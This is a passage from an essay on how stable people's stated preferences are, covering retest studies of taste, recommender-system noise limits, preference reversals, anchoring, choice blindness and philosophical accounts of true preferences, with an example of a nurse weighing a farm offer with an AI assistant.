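| 3–6 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 22% |
| 7–9 | 9 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 54% |
| 11–16 | 11 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 20–22 | 16 | 2.93 | 1.07 | 59% |
| 30 and over (average 41) | 12 | 2.79 | 1.21 | 54% |
| Elderly (average 74) | 15 | 2.31 | 1.69 | 36% |

*Index from Pugach and colleagues; the last two columns follow from it.*

Every group was more consistent than chance, but the youngest children and the elderly were clearly less consistent than most of the others. Pugach and colleagues fit a curve that peaks at about age 17, but the age of the peak is very uncertain because the four groups between the youngest and the elderly had only 9 to 16 people each and differed by at most 0.25. The comparison with the elderly is less reliable because they came from an earlier study in Vienna, while everyone else lived in or near a small American town. The data also don't track individuals as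 they age.

Memory is an obvious alternative explanation. In a recognition test, the youngest children and the elderly picked out about 76% of the pictures they had seen, compared with at least 94% in the other groups. Pugach and colleagues doubt that memory explains much, since earlier studies found that people with Alzheimer's disease were about as consistent as healthy people of the same age, despite remembering far less. In their own data, people who recognised more pictures had more stable preferences among landscapes, but not among painted portraits. Small children may also find it hard to rank eight pictures, which would make their tastes look less stable than they are.

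Pugach and colleagues conclude that human taste is "rather unstable at all stages of life", pointing out that even the steadiest group moved each picture by more than one place on average. That is a smaller change than it sounds. If every picture swapped places with its neighbour, the average move would be one place, but the two rankings would still correlate at 0.90. A ranking also forces people to separate pictures they like almost equally.

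The paper supports its conclusion with an average correlation of only 0.27 between the two rankings. That is hard to reconcile with the index, because the average move across the whole sample was 1.44 places, which would normally go with a correlation of around 0.6. Both figures come from the same rankings, so one of them is probably wrong.

The kind of picture hardly affected stability, with average scores running from 2.47 for landscape photographs to 2.65 for landscape paintings. But when Pugach and colleagues compared how the same person ranked the paintings and the matching photographs, the scores were only about 2.0 to 2.2 for landscapes and 1.6 for portraits, not far above chance. They suggest treating this comparison as a retest without the influence of memory. However, a person can have good reasons to like a painting of someone more than a photograph of them, so the low scores don't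 necessarily show inconsistency. Still, an assistant probably couldn't learn much about which faces a user likes from the user's favourite painted portraits.

### Liking a picture and liking a kind of picture

People's broad preferences can be much more stable than their ratings of individual works. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reanalyses art ratings by 553 people, most of whom had rated hundreds of works. It measures each person's preference for abstract over figurative art as the difference between their average ratings of the two. When this difference was calculated separately for two halves of the works, the results correlated at 0.96.

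Averaging over hundreds of works cancels most of the error, as it did for self-descriptions of risk taking. But comparing the two halves is not the same as retesting people after an interval, because someone who liked abstract art only while doing the ratings would look just as steady. In the same analysis, 62% of the variation in ratings was residual, which was interpreted as a sign of large individual differences. Some of that residual must be private taste, since the preference for abstract art recurred across different works. The rest could be private taste or error, because no one rated the same work twice.

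A high correlation can also come from how generously people rate overall, which is of little use to a recommender. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, had 52 people rate the beauty of 24 images twice in one session, and reported a retest correlation of 0.93. They averaged each person's ratings over all the images before correlating them, so the figure measures whether people who gave higher ratings than others the first time did so again. A person could completely reverse their order of preference and keep the same average.

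Pombo and colleagues also tested how well people know their own ratings. Participants estimated the average and the spread of their ratings for two sets of four images. The estimated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.74 and 0.64, but the estimated spreads correlated at only 0.18 and 0.09, neither statistically significant. People may know roughly how much they like a group of images but not how much their ratings vary. Estimating spread is hard in general, though. When the same people estimated the spread of plain numbers, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.41.

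Some personal tastes carry over from one kind of image to another. In *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior*, models fitted to each person separately predicted that person's art ratings with an average correlation of 0.55 when trained on their other art ratings, and 0.35 when trained on their ratings of faces. If art ratings were as noisy as Bruder and colleagues' voice ratings, the best possible score would be 0.70, so 0.55 would be closer to the maximum than it appears.

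### The magic barrier in film ratings

Designers of film recommenders ran into inconsistent users early on. Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, trace the problem back to 1995, when Hill and colleagues ran a film recommendation service by email and asked users to rate films from a list of 500. Hill and colleagues already cited the square-root rule as the upper limit on prediction. Herlocker and colleagues later wondered whether recommenders were approaching a "magic barrier" beyond which they couldn't get much more accurate. In 2009, Amatriain and colleagues had users rate films again to study the noise in their ratings directly.

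Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier from the same model of a stable part plus error, X = T + E. For a user's rating r of a film, it becomes

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the stable part. If a recommender predicts f, its error is r − f = (μ − f) + ε. Squaring this gives three terms, but the one that multiplies (μ − f) by ε averages zero because ε does. The average squared error is therefore

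(μ − f)² + Var(ε).

The best possible recommender predicts μ for every user and film, which removes the first term and leaves Var(ε). The magic barrier, which is the square root of Var(ε) averaged over users and films, is the lowest root-mean-square error that any recommender can reach under this model. If ratings have standard deviation s and retest reliability ρ, the barrier is s√(1 − ρ). For example, with a standard deviation of one star and a reliability of 0.64, even the best recommender would have an error of 0.6 stars.

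To measure the barrier, researchers need repeated ratings. In spring 2011, the German film site Moviepilot asked users to rate films again, and 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings. If a user's two ratings of a film differ by d, d²/2 is an unbiased estimate of the error variance. Said and Bellogín's procedure gives d²/4 because it divides by the number of ratings instead of by one fewer. The formula in Bellogín and colleagues' earlier paper gives d².

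If ratings on Moviepilot's scale of 0 to 10 typically changed by two points when people rated a film again, the barrier would be 1.4 points, but the 2018 procedure would put it at 1 and the earlier formula at 2. A recommender with an error of 1.6 would seem to have plenty of room for improvement under the 2018 procedure, but under the earlier formula it would already be below the barrier and presumably fitting noise.

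Like the square-root ceiling, the barrier doesn't limit a recommender that can predict some of the error. Said and Bellogín count changes of taste, moods and social influences as part of that error. The ratings may also be less independent than the model assumes, since seeing a site's prediction can change the rating a user gives.

Bellogín and colleagues wanted to identify inconsistent users without asking anyone to rate films twice. They called users "coherent" if their ratings varied little among films of the same kind, such as comedies. Coherent users tended to have lower barriers (the strongest rank correlation was −0.46). When the researchers split Moviepilot users into two halves by coherence, a standard recommender had an error of 20 points on a 100-point scale for the more coherent half and 26 for the less coherent half.

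But coherence may have little to do with having a clear taste for comedies. When Bellogín and colleagues ignored genres and other film features and used only the overall variation in a user's ratings, the correlation was nearly as strong, at −0.43. Someone who gives almost every film a 7 or an 8 can't change a rating by much and is easy to predict to within a point. Measured in points, they look consistent even if they choose between 7 and 8 at random.

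### Predicting one person's taste in images

Personalised predictors have to show that they have learned something about the user beyond what most people like. Goree, Khoo and Crandall tested this in *Correct for Whom?* with new judgements of photographs from an existing dataset. Each of 165 people judged about 100 pairs, choosing the photograph they enjoyed more or one of three answers that expressed no preference. Twenty pairs were the same for everyone, and the other 80 differed for each person. The dataset's average scores, collected earlier from other people, predicted the new answers 42.7% of the time. Guessing among the three possible outcomes (one photograph, the other, or no preference) would be right about a third of the time.

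Goree and colleagues then personalised a model trained on general aesthetic scores, using each person's answers to the 20 common pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but its standard deviation across people nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Personalisation therefore improved predictions for some people and worsened them for others.

They also argue that the dataset's average scores represent some people's tastes much better than others', because accuracy ranged from 29% to 57.5% from person to person. Much of that range could be luck. If everyone's true accuracy were 42.7%, each person's score over 80 pairs would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the lowest and highest of 165 people would typically score around 28% and 57%. Luck can't explain the wider spread after personalisation. But since people judged each pair only once, it isn't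 clear how much of the remaining error came from the model and how much from people who would have answered differently the next day.

*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting individual taste across several kinds of image, includes 12 images of each kind that people rated twice. That may be enough to estimate consistency across the whole group, but it gives only a rough estimate for any one person. With 12 images, a retest correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.91, so a researcher couldn't reliably tell consistent raters from inconsistent ones.

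*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste and then predicts their ratings of images. More than two weeks after first rating the images, participants rated 45 test images again and tried to predict other participants' ratings. The humans in the title are people guessing a stranger's taste, so the result doesn't show that the AI knows a person's taste better than the person does. The repeated ratings allow a harder test, which compares the AI's predictions with the person's own earlier ratings. The AI can't be compared with people's forecasts of their own ratings, because participants forecast only other people's.

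## Experiments that change the answer without changing the options

A retest asks people the same question in the same way twice, so it can't show whether they would have answered differently if asked another way. Even when the options stay the same, an answer that is stable under one set of conditions can change under another. A user's answers could therefore be perfectly steady on a retest and still leave it unclear what an assistant should do.

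### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced such answers with pairs of gambles. The two gambles in a pair had about the same expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values are

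safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should put the higher price on it. But in the first experiment, 73% of the 173 students asked for more money to give up the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

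| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price they named | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Stakes | Imaginary | Imaginary | Real money |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% of pairs | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 3.1% of pairs | 12.7% | 4.8% |
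| Reversals as a share of choices of the safer bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Reversals as a share of choices of the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

*Shares of pairs from Lichtenstein and Slovic; the last two rows follow from them.*

The 14 people in the third experiment had good reason to answer carefully. They made each choice and stated each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the third, which counted for real money.

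Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random slips could explain the reversals. In their model, a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of pairs in which both answers favour the safer bet and in which both favour the long shot, and let b and c be the shares for the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies

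p(1 − p) = (ad − bc)/((a + d) − (b + c)).

For the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments rule the model out in the same way.

The weak point of this argument is the model's assumption that a slip is equally likely whichever bet the person prefers. Pricing errors are probably lopsided. Hardly anyone would ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, but a careless price for the long shot could be anywhere up to $16. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while prices for the safer bets averaged seven cents below. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people start from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough downwards. If so, one could treat the prices as mistaken and trust the choices.

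However, neither people's choices nor their prices took everything about the bets into account. Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, choices depended heavily on which bet had the larger possible loss (r = 0.82) but not on how much more the long shot could pay (r = −0.03). Prices depended on the possible winnings but not on the losses.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also left a transcript of an interview with a student who, three times out of three, chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He then priced the first bet at 400 points every time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. His flip rate was zero within each task, but his prices ranked the bets in the opposite order from his choices.

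A trader could exploit the student. Using his last prices, the trader sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buys the safer bet back for 400. The student has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, so the trader can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this "money pump" to participants who wouldn't revise inconsistent answers. Of the 11 people they interviewed after the third experiment, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused. The revised answers were more consistent, but it isn't clear that they were closer to what people wanted, since an experimenter had been pressing for a revision.

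Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the original student experiment in Las Vegas and found reversals both for bets that make money on average and for bets that lose it (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

### An irrelevant number and a price

The amount people will pay for a product can also depend on a number that has nothing to do with it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked whether the students would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Either answer could be binding, so the students had a reason to answer truthfully.

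| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Keyboard ÷ trackball | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.4 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 | $14.45 | $22.45 | 1.6 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 | $12.55 | $18.09 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.3 |

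*Average maximum prices from Ariely and colleagues; the ratios follow from them.*

Students with the highest digits offered about three times as much for these products as students with the lowest. Yet every group valued a keyboard at roughly two trackballs, and more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not a single figure. Suppose a shopper would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, she could say yes or no. Once she says yes, she has to value both bottles at $25 or more, and the rare one above the ordinary one. Her later answers will agree with the first because she remembers it, so her preferences would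 look stable in a retest.

The students may have taken the number as a hint about market prices. So Ariely and colleagues turned to an unpleasant high-pitched tone, which has no market price. All 132 participants heard it for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others answered the same question about 50 cents, and the rest weren't asked. Over nine trials with real payments, the 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents to hear the tone, and the 10-cent group asked for 40.

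When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated this experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original difference was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and small studies that report effects this large often overestimate them. The product experiment was smaller still, with only 11 students in each row of the table above, so the threefold difference is probably not a reliable estimate, even if the direction is right.

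In a further experiment, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security number as the anchor for a longer sound. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. Both groups then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering that a carton of milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. It seems to have influenced how students converted their dislike into dollars but not how much they disliked the sound, though 90 people are too few to rule out a small effect on the dislike.

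### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Keswani and colleagues recommended collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. But people will give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

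Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and at most 26% when swaps they identified in a later interview are included. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. When explaining their choice, some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Hall (2010) reports the same effect with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

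Perhaps participants noticed the trick but were too polite or embarrassed to say so. The figures are partly consistent with this, since participants may have reported about as many detections in the interview as during the task. The interview also made detections easy to report, because the experimenters explained the trick and then let anyone who said they had noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. If they had stopped after their first open question, they would have recorded only one extra detection. So a participant's silence during the task is weak evidence that they noticed nothing.

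Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews confirmed the effect was real and not a fear of speaking up. The same fear could have kept people silent in the interview, but they would have had to stay silent even after the experimenters had described the trick and invited them to speak. Many were surprised or even disbelieving when they heard about it. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% had just said they would spot such a swap.

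Johansson and colleagues accept that asking directly after each swap would probably have revealed more detections, and that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been looking for them. Their result concerns how closely people keep track of their choices when they have no reason to be suspicious. The faces in each pair were also roughly matched for attractiveness, so many participants probably had only a weak preference.

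People's later preferences are better evidence that they hadn't secretly noticed the swaps. Johansson (2013) found that after a swap, people came to favour the face they had been led to think they had chosen. Someone who had noticed would have had little reason to do that.

### Liking something more after choosing it

Psychologists had believed since 1956 that choosing changes preferences. In Jack Brehm's free-choice design, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The "spread" is how far the chosen item's rating rises plus how far the rejected item's rating falls, and dozens of experiments found a positive spread. The usual explanation is that people feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, and ease it by liking the rejected item less.

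Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the ratings of chosen and rejected options can spread apart even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose 100 people give two paintings the same rating, but the ratings are rough. Half of the people actually like the first painting one point more, and the other half like the second one point more. Everyone chooses the painting they actually prefer, then rates both again, this time accurately on average. The chosen painting started level with the rejected one and finishes a point ahead on average, so the spread is 1. This happens because the experimenters used each person's choice to identify the painting that person already preferred.

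Chen and Risen measured this artefact by having 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made the choice after the first ranking and before the second, as in the usual design, and had a spread of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, so the choice couldn't have affected either ranking, but they still had a spread of 1.75. In a second experiment, with 100 students who expected to take home the print they chose, the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94.

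The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of choosing itself. Pooled across the experiments, it is about 0.8 places, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.6. This may be slightly too low because the students who chose last did so soon after their second ranking. A passing mood could have affected both, making the choice agree with the ranking and inflating the artefact.

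Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that, under mild assumptions, the usual design always produces a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. It holds when the two items start with equal ratings, but the spread can be negative when they don't. Suppose everyone really likes painting A one point more than painting B, but the experimenter picks people who happened to rate it two points higher. Their second ratings will put A ahead by one point on average, because the first gap was partly chance. If 90% choose A, the spread for that group is −1, and the spread for the 10% who choose B is +1. The average is −0.8, again without any change in preferences.

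Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed. But since the bias can be positive or negative, they argue that decades of positive results still point to a real effect. That argument seems to trust the old experiments too much. When Chen and Risen measured the bias in real people, it was positive in both experiments, accounting for 80% of the apparent change in the first and about half in the second.

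In newer designs, participants' tastes don't affect which item counts as chosen, which avoids the problem. Sharot (2010) made people believe they had picked certain holiday destinations when the experimenter had fixed the outcome, and they still rated those destinations higher afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the experiments that were free of the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

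Some experiments have not found that choosing changes preferences. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, participants compared the items directly and showed no sign of a change after choosing. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered online experiment that in effect randomised people's first choices between lotteries and paid them according to their decisions. It found no evidence that people go on to favour whatever they happened to choose. People may be less likely to reconsider a lottery with stated odds and prizes than a holiday, which could explain why this result differs from the meta-analysis. On the present evidence, choosing probably does change some preferences a little, but by less than the classic experiments suggested.

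The change may also last. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people still rated destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves instead of following a computer's instructions. Because people tend to choose what they already like, existing preferences could explain this difference, so the finding depends on how well the researchers allowed for them.

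Cognitive dissonance is less well supported as the explanation. In a related test, people act against their own attitudes and then supposedly adjust those attitudes to match what they did. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this test in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* and failed to replicate the classic result. Sleegers (2024) cautions in *When replication fails* that a failure in one design can't refute the whole theory.

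### Constructed or discovered

Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences while answering. The economist Charles Plott argued that people have coherent preferences but need experience and feedback to discover them. Plott knew the anomalies well. According to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, he and David Grether had drawn economists' attention to preference reversal in 1979.

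Whether people discover their preferences or construct them, both views predict that answers about unfamiliar choices will depend on the wording, the first number mentioned and the method of asking, either because there is no preference yet or because the person hasn't found it. Both also allow answers to become steadier with practice, so high retest reliability among experienced people can't show which view is right. The views differ on where the answers end up. If people discover their preferences, those who started from different anchors should converge on the same prices, and choosing and pricing should come to agree. If people construct them, each person's answers could settle wherever they began.

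Ariely and colleagues tested this directly. Over nine trials, in which people could hear the tone and collect their payment, the prices in the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not converge. They did not converge in an auction either, where 53 students in small groups bid for the chance to be paid for listening, after anchors of 10 cents or $1. Bids within each group moved closer together, but towards a level that still depended on the group's anchor. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds, each with its own anchor. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three anchors in one of two orders, but students who started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started with 10 cents.

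These results favour construction, but they are a weak test of Plott's view. The sessions lasted only about 25 minutes. In the nine-trial experiment, people with the high anchor asked for too much money in most trials, so they heard the tone only 2.8 times on average, against 4.5 times for those with the low anchor. The people who most needed experience of the tone therefore got less of it. If the anchor's initial effect is as small as Maniadis and colleagues found, a study would also need far more people to show whether it fades.

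The gambling experiments don't settle the question either. Reversals were less common with real money and repeated questions than in the first experiment, as Plott would expect, but people who chose the safer bet still reversed more than half the time. Most people who reconsidered did so after an argument with the experimenter, not after losing money. Plott had in mind practice in which people live with the consequences of their answers before answering again, and repeating a question doesn't provide that.

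Each view may be partly right, because people seem to have had an order of preference before anyone asked but to have made up the prices on the spot. Nearly all of Ariely and colleagues' business students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, whatever their digits. In the experiment with the longer sound, the anchor had no detectable effect on how annoying people ranked it. An assistant would therefore do better to ask a user which of two hotels they prefer than to ask what each is worth to them. Even then, it should be cautious, because the student with the two gambles chose one as steadily as he put a higher price on the other.

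## What a person's true preferences might be

If people form some of their preferences while answering, an assistant can't claim to know what a user really wants without a standard for which of the user's answers is right. A *true preference* is what a person really wants according to a given theory, as opposed to what they say or do on one occasion, and the theories differ a great deal.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a hospital nurse named Ruth has been offered her uncle's farm. She discusses the offer with an AI assistant that remembers past conversations. Over two months, she tells it seven times that she wants to stay at the hospital and four times that she wants the farm. Most of the farm answers come after night shifts.

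### Taking Ruth at her word

The simplest theory is that Ruth truly prefers whatever she prefers at the moment. By this theory, she was right both on Monday, when she wanted the hospital, and on Thursday, when she wanted the farm. Since her reasons don't have to be inspected, they can't become an excuse to overrule her.

But people can want things because of false beliefs. Suppose Ruth turns down the farm because she once saw the accounts for a bad year and thinks it loses money. An assistant that helps her refuse isn't giving her what she would want if she knew the truth. Defenders of actual preferences can reply that Ruth wants a secure income, and wants the hospital only as a way to get it. The assistant can then correct her about how to get a secure income while still deferring to her goal.

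That reply doesn't help with the eleven answers, because she had the same belief about the accounts on all eleven days. She also can't sell the farm and buy it back whenever her answer changes. She has to base a decision that lasts for years on one of her answers, and the theory gives no reason to pick one over another.

### What Ruth would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest preferences*, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with perfect care, and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice. He also wanted to protect what he called preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants can ultimately settle what is good for them. He thought that telling Ruth she wants something bad for her makes sense only as a claim that it conflicts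 with her own deeper preferences.

Even a true preference in this sense isn't always one that other people should satisfy. When Harsanyi combined everyone's preferences to work out what would be best for society, he left out sadism, envy and malice, however well informed they were.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to apply to Ruth. Someone can show her the farm's recent accounts and point out that she has been comparing her salary before tax with the farm's profit after it. The condition about her state of mind is harder to apply. Night shifts may leave her too miserable to judge, or a quiet week may make her forget how miserable the job can be. Harsanyi could reply that we make such judgements all the time (most people would advise against resigning at four in the morning) and that hard cases don't discredit the easy ones. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later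 applied the idea to drug addiction, where it is much clearer which state of mind to distrust. It is unclear for Ruth, and her true preference depends on it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed calling a thing good if a person would still desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a process in which the patient repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that would affect the desire, and nobody tells the patient what to value. Suppose Ruth dreads the farm because she fell off a tractor when she was six. Her dread counts as rational if it remains after she has thoroughly taken in how rarely she would need to drive one, but not if it fades.

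Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. The difference matters because a fully informed Ruth would already know what the farm was like and have no use for a trial month there, but she might strongly recommend one to the actual Ruth.

### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that the presentation affects what people want. Ruth could learn about lambing from a table of death rates, a film or a neighbour's stories. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet each might leave her with a different desire. Brandt could require that she would have the same desire however the facts were presented, but few desires might meet that requirement.

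Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". To compare two lives properly, the informed Ruth has to know what each is like from the inside, and a description won't be enough for unfamiliar lives. If she lives them one after the other, she reaches the farm remembering forty years on the wards, so she can't experience it as a farmer without those memories would. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she gives two verdicts, each as someone shaped by that life, and it isn't clear how to combine them. If she then gets all her memories back at the end, she becomes yet another person, whose verdict might depend on which life she remembers more fondly.

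Connie Rosati made two related arguments in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that what is good for people has to connect with what they care about. An adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out, but someone without it may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

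Her second argument is that the idea of an ideal adviser may be incoherent. Living a life of close attention to others, or one of stubborn insensitivity, changes the person who judges it in a way that tasting an ice cream doesn't. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both lives would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to *full* information. Rosati might accept a theory based only on what Ruth would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the stronger theory against another of Rosati's complaints, that it ties people to the motives they have now and leaves out who they hope to become. He answers that a person's ideals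 are already among their motives. A defender can also accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking, and that a good theory shouldn't rank them.

The modest version seems to me the easiest to defend, but it doesn't give a single answer either. Ruth could learn all she can by spending a month on the farm or a month with retired nurses. Either would leave her well informed in an ordinary sense, but what she wanted afterward might depend on which she chose.

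David Enoch asked why we should idealise a person's preferences at all. We check a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If Ruth's informed wants make a life good for her, rather than detecting what was already good, it is less obvious why they should count for more than her uninformed ones. Ruth could answer that she doesn't want to choose on the basis of false accounts. That's a good reason to give her the facts, but it rests on something the actual Ruth cares about. Enoch's question also raises a problem for the model of answers as a stable part plus error, which treats each answer like the reading on a watch that runs slightly fast or slow.

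### The desires Ruth wants to act on

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that craving. The craving is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. The addict also has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, the wish that some other desire would win. When the craving wins anyway, Frankfurt thought, the addict is acting on a force that is in an important sense not his own.

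Perhaps Ruth tells the assistant that she wants to stay mostly because she is afraid of change, and that she hates making decisions out of fear. A theory based on Frankfurt's idea could then treat the farm as her true preference, even though she has chosen the hospital seven times out of eleven.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Ruth's fear needs her approval before it counts, her approval might need approving too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that people can end the series by committing wholeheartedly, so that they have no doubt about which desire they want to act on. But a man who grew up ashamed of being gay might wholeheartedly want to be rid of his attraction to men, and few people would now say this was what he truly wanted. If approval counts only when it forms under decent conditions, someone has to say which conditions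 are decent, as with idealised preferences.

An assistant can at least ask Ruth which of her desires she wants to act on. Her reply will be another stated preference, which could also change after a night shift.

Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often adjust their wants to what they can get without noticing, and that they can be perfectly happy with the wants that result. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose Ruth applied to medical school at nineteen, didn't get in, and now says she never wanted to be a doctor. If she gives that answer every time anyone asks, her stated preference is perfectly stable, but on Elster's view it could still have formed because she had no choice.

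He distinguished adaptation from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. Someone who has tried the grapes and found them sour should still think they are sour when a ladder appears. If Ruth's lack of interest in medicine vanishes as soon as a medical school offers her a place, it was probably adaptation.

The objection is that everyone's wants adapt to something. If outsiders may discount preferences for being adapted, they can dismiss what poor or disabled people say about their own lives, even when those people value their lives for good reasons. Defenders can answer that suspecting a preference is adapted justifies offering options, but not overriding refusals. An assistant could tell Ruth which medical schools take older students without concluding that she secretly wants to go.

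### A rational agent inside the real one

Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from the textbook model of rational choice. Much like Harsanyi, they often treat inconsistent answers as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this implicitly assume that a person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, stuck inside a faulty psychology. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes people in this model as rational beings wrapped in a layer of irrationality.

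In their main example, a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. The customer could know all about both foods, reason flawlessly, and still find cake more tempting when it's at the front. Good reasoning removes false beliefs and bad inferences, but it doesn't necessarily make a changeable appetite fixed. If we corrected every mistake in Ruth's eleven answers, she might still want the farm on some days and the hospital on others.

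The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a version of welfare economics against this criticism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Defenders can also keep purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. A lawyer can work out a consistent reading of a contradictory will without supposing that the person who wrote it ever had that reading in mind. Similarly, an economist could look for the consistent set of preferences that best fits everything Ruth believes and wants. But more than one set may fit, since discarding either the farm answers or the hospital answers would make Ruth consistent.

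Sugden proposes that economists stop trying to satisfy preferences. He argues that people have reason to want more opportunities to choose, whatever they then choose, and that economists can recommend arrangements that everyone would accept for that reason. For Ruth, that might mean asking the hospital for unpaid leave so that both options stay open, but this doesn't help her choose between them when the uncle wants an answer.

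### Keeping only what holds in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They rank option x above option y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available, in any *frame*. A frame is a way of presenting the choice that shouldn't affect its value. Bernheim explains that this approach defines welfare directly by what people choose, without reference to any underlying goal.

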